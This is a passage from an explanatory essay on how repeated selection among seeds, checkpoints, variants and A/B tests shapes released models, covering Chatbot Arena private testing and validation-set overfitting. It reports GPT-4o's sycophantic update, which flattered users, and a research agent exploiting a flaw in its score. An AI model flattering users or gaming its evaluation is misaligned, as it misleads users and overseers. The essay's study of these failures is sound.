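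Near the optimum, the average loss rises quadratically in every direction that matters. If γ settings matter, the combinations whose loss is within t of the minimum fill a region with a radius proportional to √t, and so a volume proportional to t^(γ/2). The chance that a random draw lands in this region is proportional to its volume. Lourie and colleagues estimate γ at about 2 for the image classifier and 1 for the text classifier, both below the number of settings they varied.

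With γ = 2, the losses in this region are spread evenly between the best possible value and the region's edge. Before any seed noise, the best of K draws from the region falls short of the optimum by an average of 1/(K+1) of the region's range. If the range were 5 points, 9 draws would leave a gap of 0.5 points and 40 draws would leave 0.12, the same size as the seed noise. Further draws would mostly find lucky seeds. The expected best rises without limit in the bell-curve table, but a sweep has a ceiling, and r falls as the search approaches it.

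Checkpoints from late in one run differ little in quality, but their scores still fluctuate. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last 30 checkpoints of a language model with a billion weights covered a range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. If the fluctuations were independent, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Lark's sixth checkpoint could easily beat its eighth by 0.4 points without being any better.

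Heineman and colleagues also trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints usually also varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer with only one run can therefore use its late checkpoints to roughly estimate the noise between seeds.

Heineman and colleagues then compared this noise with the differences between 25 models trained on different data. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the standard deviation across late checkpoints. If all 25 models were equally good, noise alone would produce a ratio of about 3.9, so only ratios well above that indicate real differences. For billion-weight models, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 9.8 on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 6.6 on ARC Challenge.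 Assuming bell curves again, these correspond to an r of roughly 0.98, 0.84 and 0.65. The ratio was only 1.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), so choosing training data by that score would be close to choosing at random. When they used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two datasets would do better at a billion, they were right for 89% of pairs on MMLU and 46% on GSM8K.

A better metric can recover much of this. Many benchmarks record only whether an answer is right, but a developer can instead measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer. On a harder mathematics benchmark, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and the share of correct predictions from 51% to 90%. Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints also helps, but less. It raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% across all 30 benchmarks combined. Both methods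 increase the real selection without training more candidates.

### Does behaviour vary more than accuracy?

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs with different seeds gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If four answers were equally common, the runs would agree on about 62% of questions. Models this small guess a lot, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

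*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The models become more alike early in training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models converge faster in this last phase, while smaller ones never become as alike as they were before. Frequent words converge more reliably than rare ones. Larger models may therefore differ less between seeds, but the remaining differences will tend to show up in unusual cases.

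The clearest evidence that behaviour varies more comes from Jordan's tests on unfamiliar images. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only by seed, real accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of objects. A developer who compared these classifiers only on the usual photographs would find them practically interchangeable and could miss their noticeable differences on sketches. Jordan found similar increases on two other sets of shifted images and doesn't know why they happen.

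Results on safety and bias are harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tuned models that differ only by seed, for several base models and datasets. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. That gap is large for a release decision, but it overstates the typical spread because it is the largest of many. Randomness in sampling the answers may also have added to it. In every case, fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the base model's, so the recipe mattered more than the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw gender-bias scores vary widely between seeds, which they attribute more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that there is little research on how seeds affect patterns of bias in fine-tuned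 models.

If a trait varies between seeds but isn't correlated with the validation score, picking the best-scoring seed doesn't select for or against it, so the released model gets a random draw of that trait. Small differences between runs may also grow when developers train a model on its own outputs. The judge that picks those outputs can choose only among answers the model already gives, so two runs that start slightly apart could drift in opposite directions.

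### What seeds are good for

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, sorts the uses of seeds in language research into safe and risky. The safe ones are picking a good model as part of a hyperparameter search, combining several models into a voting ensemble, and measuring how sensitive a method is to its seed. Using one fixed seed throughout is risky, and so is comparing two methods by varying only the seed. Of 85 papers Bethard read, 48 relied on a risky use, 24 of each kind.

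Bethard argues against using a single fixed seed because it doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware or software, and because an untuned seed understates what a method can do. The second reason looks weak for stable training, since Jordan's best of ten runs would have a true gain of about 0.01 points. A better reason is that a single run may have been lucky or unlucky on that particular test set. Bethard also argues that comparisons that vary only the seed sample a small and biased slice of what each method can produce. For instance, one method may win only because its learning rate happened to suit it, and adding seeds would not reveal this.

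Picking the best seed is safe in Bethard's sense because the developer chooses on validation data and reports a score on separate test data. Roth's scores are inflated because they are the same scores used to make the choice. Separate test data prevents this inflation but doesn't improve the chosen model. Extra runs would probably produce a better model for BERT-large, but they would be mostly wasted for BERT-base.

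Ensembles make much better use of the differences between seeds, because voting cancels errors that behave like independent coin flips. In one of Jordan's experiments, networks trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) averaged 87.5% accuracy individually, while a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. However, using an ensemble requires running all of its networks for each prediction.

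A developer who wants a single winner should score it again on fresh data, which is one of several corrections Clary, Foley and colleagues recommend in *Let's Play Again* (2019). They trained agents to play five Atari games, using three algorithms and ten seeds each, then ran each trained agent for 100 games. In some cases all ten agents had similar distributions of scores, so anyone who watched only a few games from each would have mistaken luck within the games for differences between seeds. Choosing by the highest score also favours erratic agents over good ones. Playing more games with a trained agent takes far less compute than training another, and the new scores don't include the luck that got the agent chosen.

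## How many candidates does a developer compare in making one model?

Developers of a large language model may train a hundred or more small models to choose its recipe, then train the full-size model only once. They make most of the remaining choices late, when they compare checkpoints and versions that differ in their final training. Few companies publish these counts, so an invented example is the easiest way to show how they combine.

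### A ledger for one model

Suppose a developer tries 32 settings on small models, then uses the best setting to train the full-size model four times with different seeds. The best run has 16 checkpoints. The developer takes the best checkpoint, trains it further in eight ways and releases the best variant.

| Stage | Candidates | log2 n (bits) | Best-of-n divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, tried on small models | 32 | 5 | 3.60 |
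| Full-size runs | 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Checkpoints | 16 | 4 | 2.65 |
| Variants | 8 | 3 | 1.74 |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 8.9 |

The developer scored only 60 candidates. Picking the best of 60 in a single step would give at most 5.9 bits of selection, or 4.5 by the best-of-n formula.

Bits add across stages because likelihoods multiply. Choosing among 32 settings makes any setting at most 32 times as likely as a blind pick would. Choosing among four runs then multiplies the chance of any particular kind of run by at most 4, and so on. Altogether the choices can make a path through the four stages at most 32 × 4 × 16 × 8 = 16,384 times as likely, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. KL divergences add in the same way, since each is an average of logarithms. (The sum is exact for the whole path. The divergence for the final model alone can be smaller, because different paths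 may lead to equivalent models.)

As with Lark, the developer needs few scores because only the winner of each stage goes on to the next. The developer therefore never scores most of the 16,384 combinations, including any in which a losing setting would have done best after further training.

The total also overstates the selection pressure on any one trait. If a trait depends only on the seed of the full-size run, only the choice among the four full-size runs can favour it, and that choice makes the trait at most four times as likely. Developers also usually use different scores at different stages. A developer might choose settings by loss, checkpoints by benchmark accuracy and the final variant by what users like, so the 14 bits don't all favour the same traits.

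### Small-scale experiments

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* has unusually full figures for SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. Its developers ran over 100 ablations, which are trial runs that change one part of the recipe to measure its effect. The main setup, a model with a billion weights, took about a day and a half to train on eight GPUs. Other ablations used the full 3-billion-weight model but trained it on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. The developers compared the runs by their loss and by their accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, usually with 1,000 questions from each.

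The ablations took 115,200 GPU-hours, and a failed start and its debugging took another 46,080. The main run took 276,480.

A hundred ablations would supply log2 100 = 6.6 bits only if all 100 had competed for one place. The playbook instead recommends changing one thing at a time, comparing it with the baseline, and then combining the changes that helped. A hundred separate yes-or-no decisions could supply up to 100 bits, or about 28 by the best-of-two formula. SmolLM3 presumably falls between these two cases, since some ablations compare several options for the same component and others show no difference worth acting on. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, the public log of an open model-building project, has several of the latter kind, including three trials of reformatted text from different sources that showed no major improvement over the control.

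The largest published sweep had a different purpose. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU-hours, to learn how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model and its training data. For a single case, a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of data, they trained 120 versions. Picking the best of those supplies at most 6.9 bits. With N for the number of weights (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers) and D for the number of training tokens, they fitted

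learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^(0.571)

For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. The loss at these settings was within 0.09% of the lowest in the 120 runs. A developer who uses the formula can skip the sweep and count zero bits of selection for that stage, although the selection still took place in Li and colleagues' runs.

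They also found that moderate changes to the best settings barely affect the loss. Earlier formulas, some of which recommend quite different settings, came within 0.4% to 1% of the lowest loss.

Sometimes a developer chooses an option that wasn't among the candidates it compared. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open language models, describes such a case. To decide how much text to take from each kind of source, the institute's researchers trained many models of 30 million weights on different mixtures. They trained about five models for each kind of source, so 24 topics of web page, for example, would call for about 120 models. They then fitted a formula that predicts benchmark results from the mixture and searched for the mixture with the best prediction. The limit of log2 n doesn't apply to this method, because it assumes that the developer picks one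 of the n candidates.

Developers can also save compute by stopping weak runs early. Suppose a developer starts 16 runs and trains each for an eighth of its planned length, then continues the best eight to a quarter, the best four to a half and the best two to the end. This uses as much compute as five full runs. The developer is still choosing among 16 runs, so the choice can supply up to 4 bits. However, most of the choice is based on early scores, which are only a proxy for the final ones. A run with a high learning rate may look bad until the rate falls near the end of training, and by then the developer may have stopped it.

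### What the budget allows

Companies that don't publish their experiments sometimes reveal what they spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research and development compute that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. For SmolLM3 the main run's share was 63%, but that figure covers one project, which started from a recipe that had worked for an earlier model.

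The OpenAI figure is less certain than its decimal place suggests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made all these estimates, based it on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Assuming two years gives $2 billion for research and a total of $5 billion. The reports relied on September 2024 documents that included projections for the rest of the year.

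For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about $9.40 on other research and development compute. If all of that had gone to full-size rivals of the released models, each release would have had about ten candidates, and choosing one would supply at most 3.4 bits. If it had all gone to experiments costing 1% of a final run, OpenAI could have run about 940 for each release, and picking one would supply up to 9.9 bits. Both figures are higher than what actually happened, because Denain and Wu's total also includes synthetic data, basic research and models that were never meant to compete for the same release. The gap between them shows that the number of candidates is hard to estimate from spending unless the size of a typical experiment is known.

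### Full-size runs and their checkpoints

For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, there were almost no full-size runs to compare. The Allen Institute developed the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then ran the main pretraining once, over about six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Making the base model took over 90% of the compute, so four full-size runs would have nearly quadrupled the total. The invented ledger's four full-size runs are therefore a high count for a large model.

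A single run can supply many checkpoints with almost no extra compute, and developers don't always count them. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, recommends giving each trial in a sweep the best validation score it reached at any time during training. A developer who does this selects a checkpoint within each trial before selecting among the trials. If the developer runs 32 trials and scores each one 20 times during training, the sweep compares 640 checkpoints, even though the developer's records list 32 candidates.

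Those 640 are much less varied than 640 separate runs. To see how much this matters, suppose that the candidates' scores follow a bell curve and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each score is then the sum of a part that all the candidates share, with a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − ρ. Choosing can't improve the shared part, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). Combining this with the rough value of √(2 ln n) for the best of n independent candidates gives

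√(1−ρ) · √(2 ln n) = √(2 ln n^(1−ρ))

The best of n correlated candidates therefore gains roughly as much as the best of n^(1−ρ) independent ones. If 16 neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75, they count as 16^0.25 = 2 independent candidates. The approximation is crude when n is this small. The exact gain is 0.88 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.85 expected from the best of three independent candidates. By either calculation, the 16 checkpoints count as about two or three independent candidates.

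With that correction, the checkpoints in the ledger contribute at most about 0.6 bits instead of 2.65, and the total falls from 8.9 to just under 7. The 2.65 bits compare the chosen checkpoint with a random one from the same run, while the 0.6 bits compare it with one from a fresh run of the same recipe. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much the choice changed the model, though it assumes all checkpoints are equally correlated, and in real runs close neighbours are more alike than distant ones. Noise in the scores would lower the 0.6 bits further.

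### Averaging in place of choosing

Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints, which researchers call merging or making a soup. A developer who decides in advance to average all the candidates doesn't choose among them, so there are zero bits of selection no matter how many models are averaged.

Averaging several copies of a model can work as well as choosing the best one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, gives results for six data mixtures used in midtraining, a shorter phase that follows the main pretraining. For each mixture, the researchers trained three copies of the model on the same data in different orders. The average of the three always equalled or beat the best single copy, so they got at least the benefit of best-of-three without relying on a validation score to pick one.

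Developers still tend to compare candidates when they decide what to average. For the OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion weights, the researchers averaged three copies trained on 100 billion tokens and one trained on 300 billion, because this did better than averaging the three alone. For Olmo 3, they merged two parallel midtraining runs and then used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared a series of merges with a single late checkpoint, ranking them on four combined measures, and kept the single checkpoint.

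Averages of the same few models are also very similar to one another. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests every average of two, three or four seeds of a small decision-making model. The 11 averages and the four original models make 15 candidates, or up to 3.9 bits of selection. The averages showed no measurable gain in accuracy on 743 test items. The average of all four still differed from its members on 6.5% of decisions, compared with 9.5% between two single seeds. Averaging seems to produce a model more typical of its training recipe, whereas choosing the top scorer tends to produce an unusual one.

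A comparison between methods can contain a hidden choice. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) proposes averaging checkpoints from several branches of training, and compares this with averaging checkpoints from only one branch. It computes a separate average for each branch and reports the strongest. With three branches, the single-branch method therefore benefits from a best-of-three choice, worth up to 1.6 bits. This error is safer than one that favors the proposed method.

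### Post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It is much shorter than pretraining, so developers can repeat it at full size. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, the researchers first trained four copies of the model on example answers, each with a different learning rate, in parallel for 36 hours. They spent about 12 more hours scoring, merging and confirming the result. Choosing one of the four supplies at most 2 bits of selection. They swept the learning rate again when training on pairs of better and worse answers, then ran several experiments with reinforcement learning. After releasing the model, they continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

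That last step also shows why it can be hard to tell where a search ends. The run that won the comparison became the starting point for more training, so any luck or bias in the choice carried over into the next model.

To guard against overfitting through all this selection, the Allen Institute set aside four benchmarks from the 43 tasks in its evaluation suite for base models and did not run them on Olmo 3 until release. Scores on those four can't have influenced the choice of a recipe or checkpoint, though scores on similar benchmarks could have.

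### The decision to release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose it. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes and kept a handful based on their scores on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but the company released it anyway.

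Nobody has published the number of versions. If there were 50 and the first cut left five, that cut supplied log2(50/5) = 3.3 bits and the A/B test supplied up to 2.3, for a total of at most log2(50) = 5.6 bits. Narrowing one pool in steps gives no more bits than choosing from it all at once. In the invented ledger, the extra bits came from making new candidates between the steps.

The division into two steps matters because the finalists were chosen by tests of intelligence and safety, but the winner was chosen by what users liked. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

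Selection probably wasn't the main cause, however. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. Choosing among five finalists could make a flattering release at most five times as likely, so flattery must already have been fairly common among them for the A/B test to matter much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GG, the model the company went back to, was also too flattering. It seems likely that training made most of the candidates sycophantic and that the A/B test then favoured one of the worst.

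A company selects even when it has only one candidate, because it decides whether to release it. If a share q of possible updates would pass the test, passing supplies log2(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit when half would pass and 0.15 when nine in ten would. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this to reinforcement learning, since the company keeps an update if it raises user retention and otherwise does nothing. The pressure is in the same direction but much weaker, because the A/B test gives one yes or no for a whole update, while reinforcement learning scores large numbers of individual answers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If half of all possible updates would have passed each time, those decisions supplied 5 bits in total.

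After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

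*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased variants on the Arena and published a score only for the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the study counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. (Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.) Choosing one of 27 supplies at most 4.75 bits, or 3.4 by the best-of-n formula. The true figure may well be lower, because the variants may have been similar and Meta may have used other scores too.

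The argument is mostly about how many points a developer gains by publishing only the best of several scores. Singh and colleagues point out that selecting the highest of several noisy scores breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling. They simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. In another simulation, a company with a weaker family of models overtook its rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

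In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the website, correctly objects that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and that the size of the gain depends entirely on it. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings, which would need a standard deviation of about 65. The simulation doesn't show whether either value is realistic.

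Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real Arena. They submitted the same model twice, as if it were two variants, and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, and got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replies that the gap between the identical models is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. That is also right, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher score gains from the noise. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, two copies of one model would typically differ by about 12 points. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real, but one pair of models isn't enough to estimate how much variants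 usually differ.

LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new users vote. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes for each model against evenly matched opponents, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would lead by about 14 points, and the best of 27 by about 13. These advantages are small next to the 100 points in the summary of findings, but a few points can be worth several places where the leaderboard is crowded.

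Fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from noise, not any part that comes from a preference for flattery. LMArena considers the rest of the gain a benefit, because the Arena has helped a company find its best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the voters' preferences match what the company's users need, and OpenAI's experience with HH shows how much the two can differ.

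The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was an option. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and lets anyone submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs several of the paper's writers and has its own models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues count four and say Cohere submitted them for the study. They repeated their accusation of handpicked scores in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

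Private testing can also supply training data, since a company sees the prompts that users send to its variants. Running three variants instead of one raised Cohere's share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. When the researchers made Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning mixture, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

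To limit the bias, Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to allow each company perhaps three variants at a time, which would cap selection at 1.6 bits per round. LMArena has a different plan. If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 fresh votes. If the score pools old and new votes, a model with 2,000 of each would keep about half of its original bias from noise.

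## Does learning from each trial select more than a single pick?

A developer who uses the result of every trial can get far more selection from the same number of trials than one who only picks a winner at the end. Suppose a recipe has 20 yes-or-no design choices, and each right answer adds the same amount to the score. The developer starts from any version, changes one choice at a time and keeps whichever version scores higher. After 20 comparisons, which take 21 trials, all 20 choices are right. That is one recipe out of 2^20, or about a million, so the comparisons have supplied 20 bits. A developer who drew complete recipes at random would need about a million trials to find the same recipe, and the best of 21 would typically have only 14 choices right.

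(The best-of-two figure of 0.28 bits doesn't apply here. It assumes two random draws, which may both be bad, whereas this developer always tries both options and gets a full bit.)

The developer doesn't have to run the trials in sequence. They could test all 20 changes in parallel, each against the same starting recipe, and then adopt every change that helped. The finished recipe would be just as good, even though nobody had scored it. A single pick keeps only the best-scoring trial and ignores the information about each choice in the other scores. Most developers still work in sequence so that they can use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is called adaptive search.

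### When the bits add up

The 20-bit figure depends on the effects of the choices adding up. At the other extreme, the score rises only when all 20 choices are right. Changing one choice at a time then almost always leaves the score unchanged, and the developer has to try about half a million combinations on average. Real recipes fall in between. For example, two changes that fix the same problem may each help alone, but using both may help little more than using one.

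The scores also have to be precise enough to show the effect of each choice. The table shows how many choices a developer limited to 40 scores gets right on average. Guessing would get 10 right.

| Noise in each score | One change at a time | Best of 40 random recipes | Balanced set of 40 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14.7 | 20 |
| As large as one choice's effect | 15.2 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Twice as large | 12.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 |

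In the second column, the developer scores both versions again for each comparison. When the noise is as large as the effect, the 20 comparisons supply only about 4 bits, and when it is twice as large they supply about 1, which is less than a single pick supplies. In the last column, each option appears in half of the 40 recipes, mixed so that the other choices cancel out, and the developer compares the average scores of the two halves. This works well because every score gives information about all 20 choices. Jordan's fully trained networks varied by about 0.15 points between seeds, so a change worth 0.07 points would fall in the bottom row.

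Finally, the developer needs useful ideas to test, since a comparison can only choose between options that someone has proposed. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. Applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, so the changes evidently combined reasonably well and weren't mostly noise. Some critics told Karpathy that this was just AutoML, an older family of automated search methods. Those methods tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas the agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what will help. Karpathy considers this a huge difference, and the 20-choice example suggests why it could be, since random changes to a working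 recipe would mostly do harm.

More trials don't guarantee a larger gain if the starting point is already good. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of training steps a model needed to reach a target loss. In about 10,000 runs, the agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, or 2%. The company found the agents very good at hyperparameter sweeps and at combining methods.

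A search can also improve the system that does the searching. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite the code of another agent that does machine-learning research. They graded each rewrite by running the new agent on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and kept the rewrite only if it beat the best grade so far. Over eight days they tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more runs, they accepted two and four rewrites.

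The final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years, on four benchmarks not used in the selection. However, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so not all of the later gains in the grade carried over. The selection also reduced how often the agent exploited a flaw in its score, from 55% to 32% of cases on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had scored this behavior.

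### What the feedback can carry

The scores can't influence a developer's choice by more bits than the feedback contains. Suppose the developer receives k yes-or-no answers. There are 2^k possible histories of answers, and the developer's method determines which model or recipe each one leads to. The chance that the final result has some trait is therefore at most the sum of the chances for those 2^k possible results. Replacing the answers with coin flips would give the average of those chances, so the real answers can make the trait at most 2^k times as likely as coin flips would. A single pick among n candidates is the special case with n possible histories.

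*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this argument to limit overfitting. If an analysis would go wrong with probability β for any fixed history, it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k·β when the developer picks it after seeing k bits of feedback.

Counting the possible patterns of success and failure gives an upper limit on the selection in a real search. There are about 2^128 ways to choose which 20 of 700 experiments succeed, so the pattern in Karpathy's search could supply up to 128 bits, compared with 9.5 for picking one of 700 candidates. For the seven accepted rewrites out of 99, the limit is 34 bits. Both agents also saw numerical results, which raises the limit. The actual selection was probably well below it, since some of the successes will have been luck and many patterns would have led to similar recipes.

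The ceiling limits how much the result depends on the feedback, not how good the result is. Suppose a developer has two excellent recipes, one for each of two kinds of hardware, and a single bit of feedback shows which kind the company uses. The developer ends up with a recipe that would be extremely rare among random ones, but almost all of that rarity came from prior knowledge. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* proves that one bit can make arbitrarily many bits of optimization possible, but only where the world is already set up to allow it.

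Numerical scores carry more than one bit each. Lark's score on 500 letters can take 501 values, or about 9 bits, so 20 scores could carry up to about 180 bits. Some of that information is about how good the recipes are, and some is about which letters happen to be in the validation set. A search that learns from each score can learn about both.

### Reusing a validation set

Agents that search adaptively often use the same validation set to guide the search and to choose the final model. *AIRA_2* (2026) argues that this inevitably causes overfitting as the search gets longer, and that a perfect search algorithm would only get better at exploiting flaws in the evaluation.

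If a developer fixes k models before seeing any scores, the chance that a given model's measured accuracy on n test items is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large. To keep this chance small, ε has to grow only as √(log k / n).

If each model can depend on earlier scores, the worst error can instead grow as √(k/n), as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain. With k = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the two formulas (using natural logarithms) give:

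- fixed models: √(9.21/50,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points
- adaptively chosen models: √(10,000/50,000) ≈ 0.45, or 45 points

These are rates of growth with the constants left out, so the figures are only rough. The attack that attains the second rate takes three steps. For a test with yes-or-no labels, the attacker:

1. submits k lists of random guesses and reads their scores
2. keeps the lists that scored above 50%
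3. submits a new list that follows the majority vote of the kept lists on each item.

Each kept list is right on slightly more than half of the items by luck. With 50,000 items, the average advantage is only about 0.18 points, but combining about 5,000 of these lists by vote produces a final list that scores about 60%. That list would still score 50% on new items, so the gain of about 10 points is all overfitting. Picking the best of the 10,000 random lists would gain only about 0.9 points. The attack combines many small effects of noise, just as the developer with 20 design choices combines many small real improvements. Only the last submission has to depend on earlier scores.

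The feedback ceiling gives no protection here. Each score on 50,000 items carries up to 15.6 bits, so 10,000 scores could carry 156,000 bits, about three times as many as the labels contain. Hardt and Recht derive a formal limit by representing the developer's possible choices as a tree with n+1 branches after each score, where n is the number of items. After k scores the tree has at most (n+1)^k endpoints, which limits the error to about √(k·log(n+1)/n). Here that limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

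Developers rarely do anything like this attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public rankings, which contestants could see throughout, with final rankings on separate data in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt and Recht give two partial explanations. Real models tend to get the same items right and wrong, so they explore far fewer possibilities than random lists do. Researchers also mostly care whether a model beats the previous best, and that comparison uses much less information than the score itself contains.

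### The ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, turn this second habit into a rule for running a competition. When a contestant submits a model, the ladder mechanism compares its score with that contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the mechanism shows it to the contestant, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

This keeps the number of possible histories small. If scores run from 0 to 1 and every improvement must exceed a margin η, there can be at most about 1/η improvements. Listing when each improvement happened and the new score is enough to describe a whole history. Blum and Hardt choose the margin to balance the error it introduces against the overfitting it prevents, and get a worst-case error that scales as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 10,000 submissions and n = 50,000 items, this is about 7 points, again ignoring constants.

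They tested a version that adjusts its own margin, using 4,000 random labels and an attack adapted to exploit the ladder. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack's score rose quickly with the number of submissions, but on the ladder the bias stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Researchers who use a validation set only to check whether a model is well above the previous best are in effect running the ladder.

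But the guarantee requires a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that a worst error of 0.01 requires about a million validation items, and points out that a contestant can defeat the ladder by opening a new account for each submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs only one account. The attacker submits models that each use a single feature of the data and notes which one caused the last jump in the score. The attacker then tries adding each of the other features to that one, again notes the last jump, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, all ten chosen features match the hidden labels only by chance. This is consistent with Blum and Hardt's guarantee, which is weak for small datasets and would allow an error of about 16 points with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items.

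Dwork and colleagues propose another way to limit the feedback. Their method compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the two agree, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the developer gets the held-out result with noise added. The developer can then use the held-out set to answer a number of questions exponential in the set's size, provided they don't overfit too often.

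### Research agents with one bit of feedback

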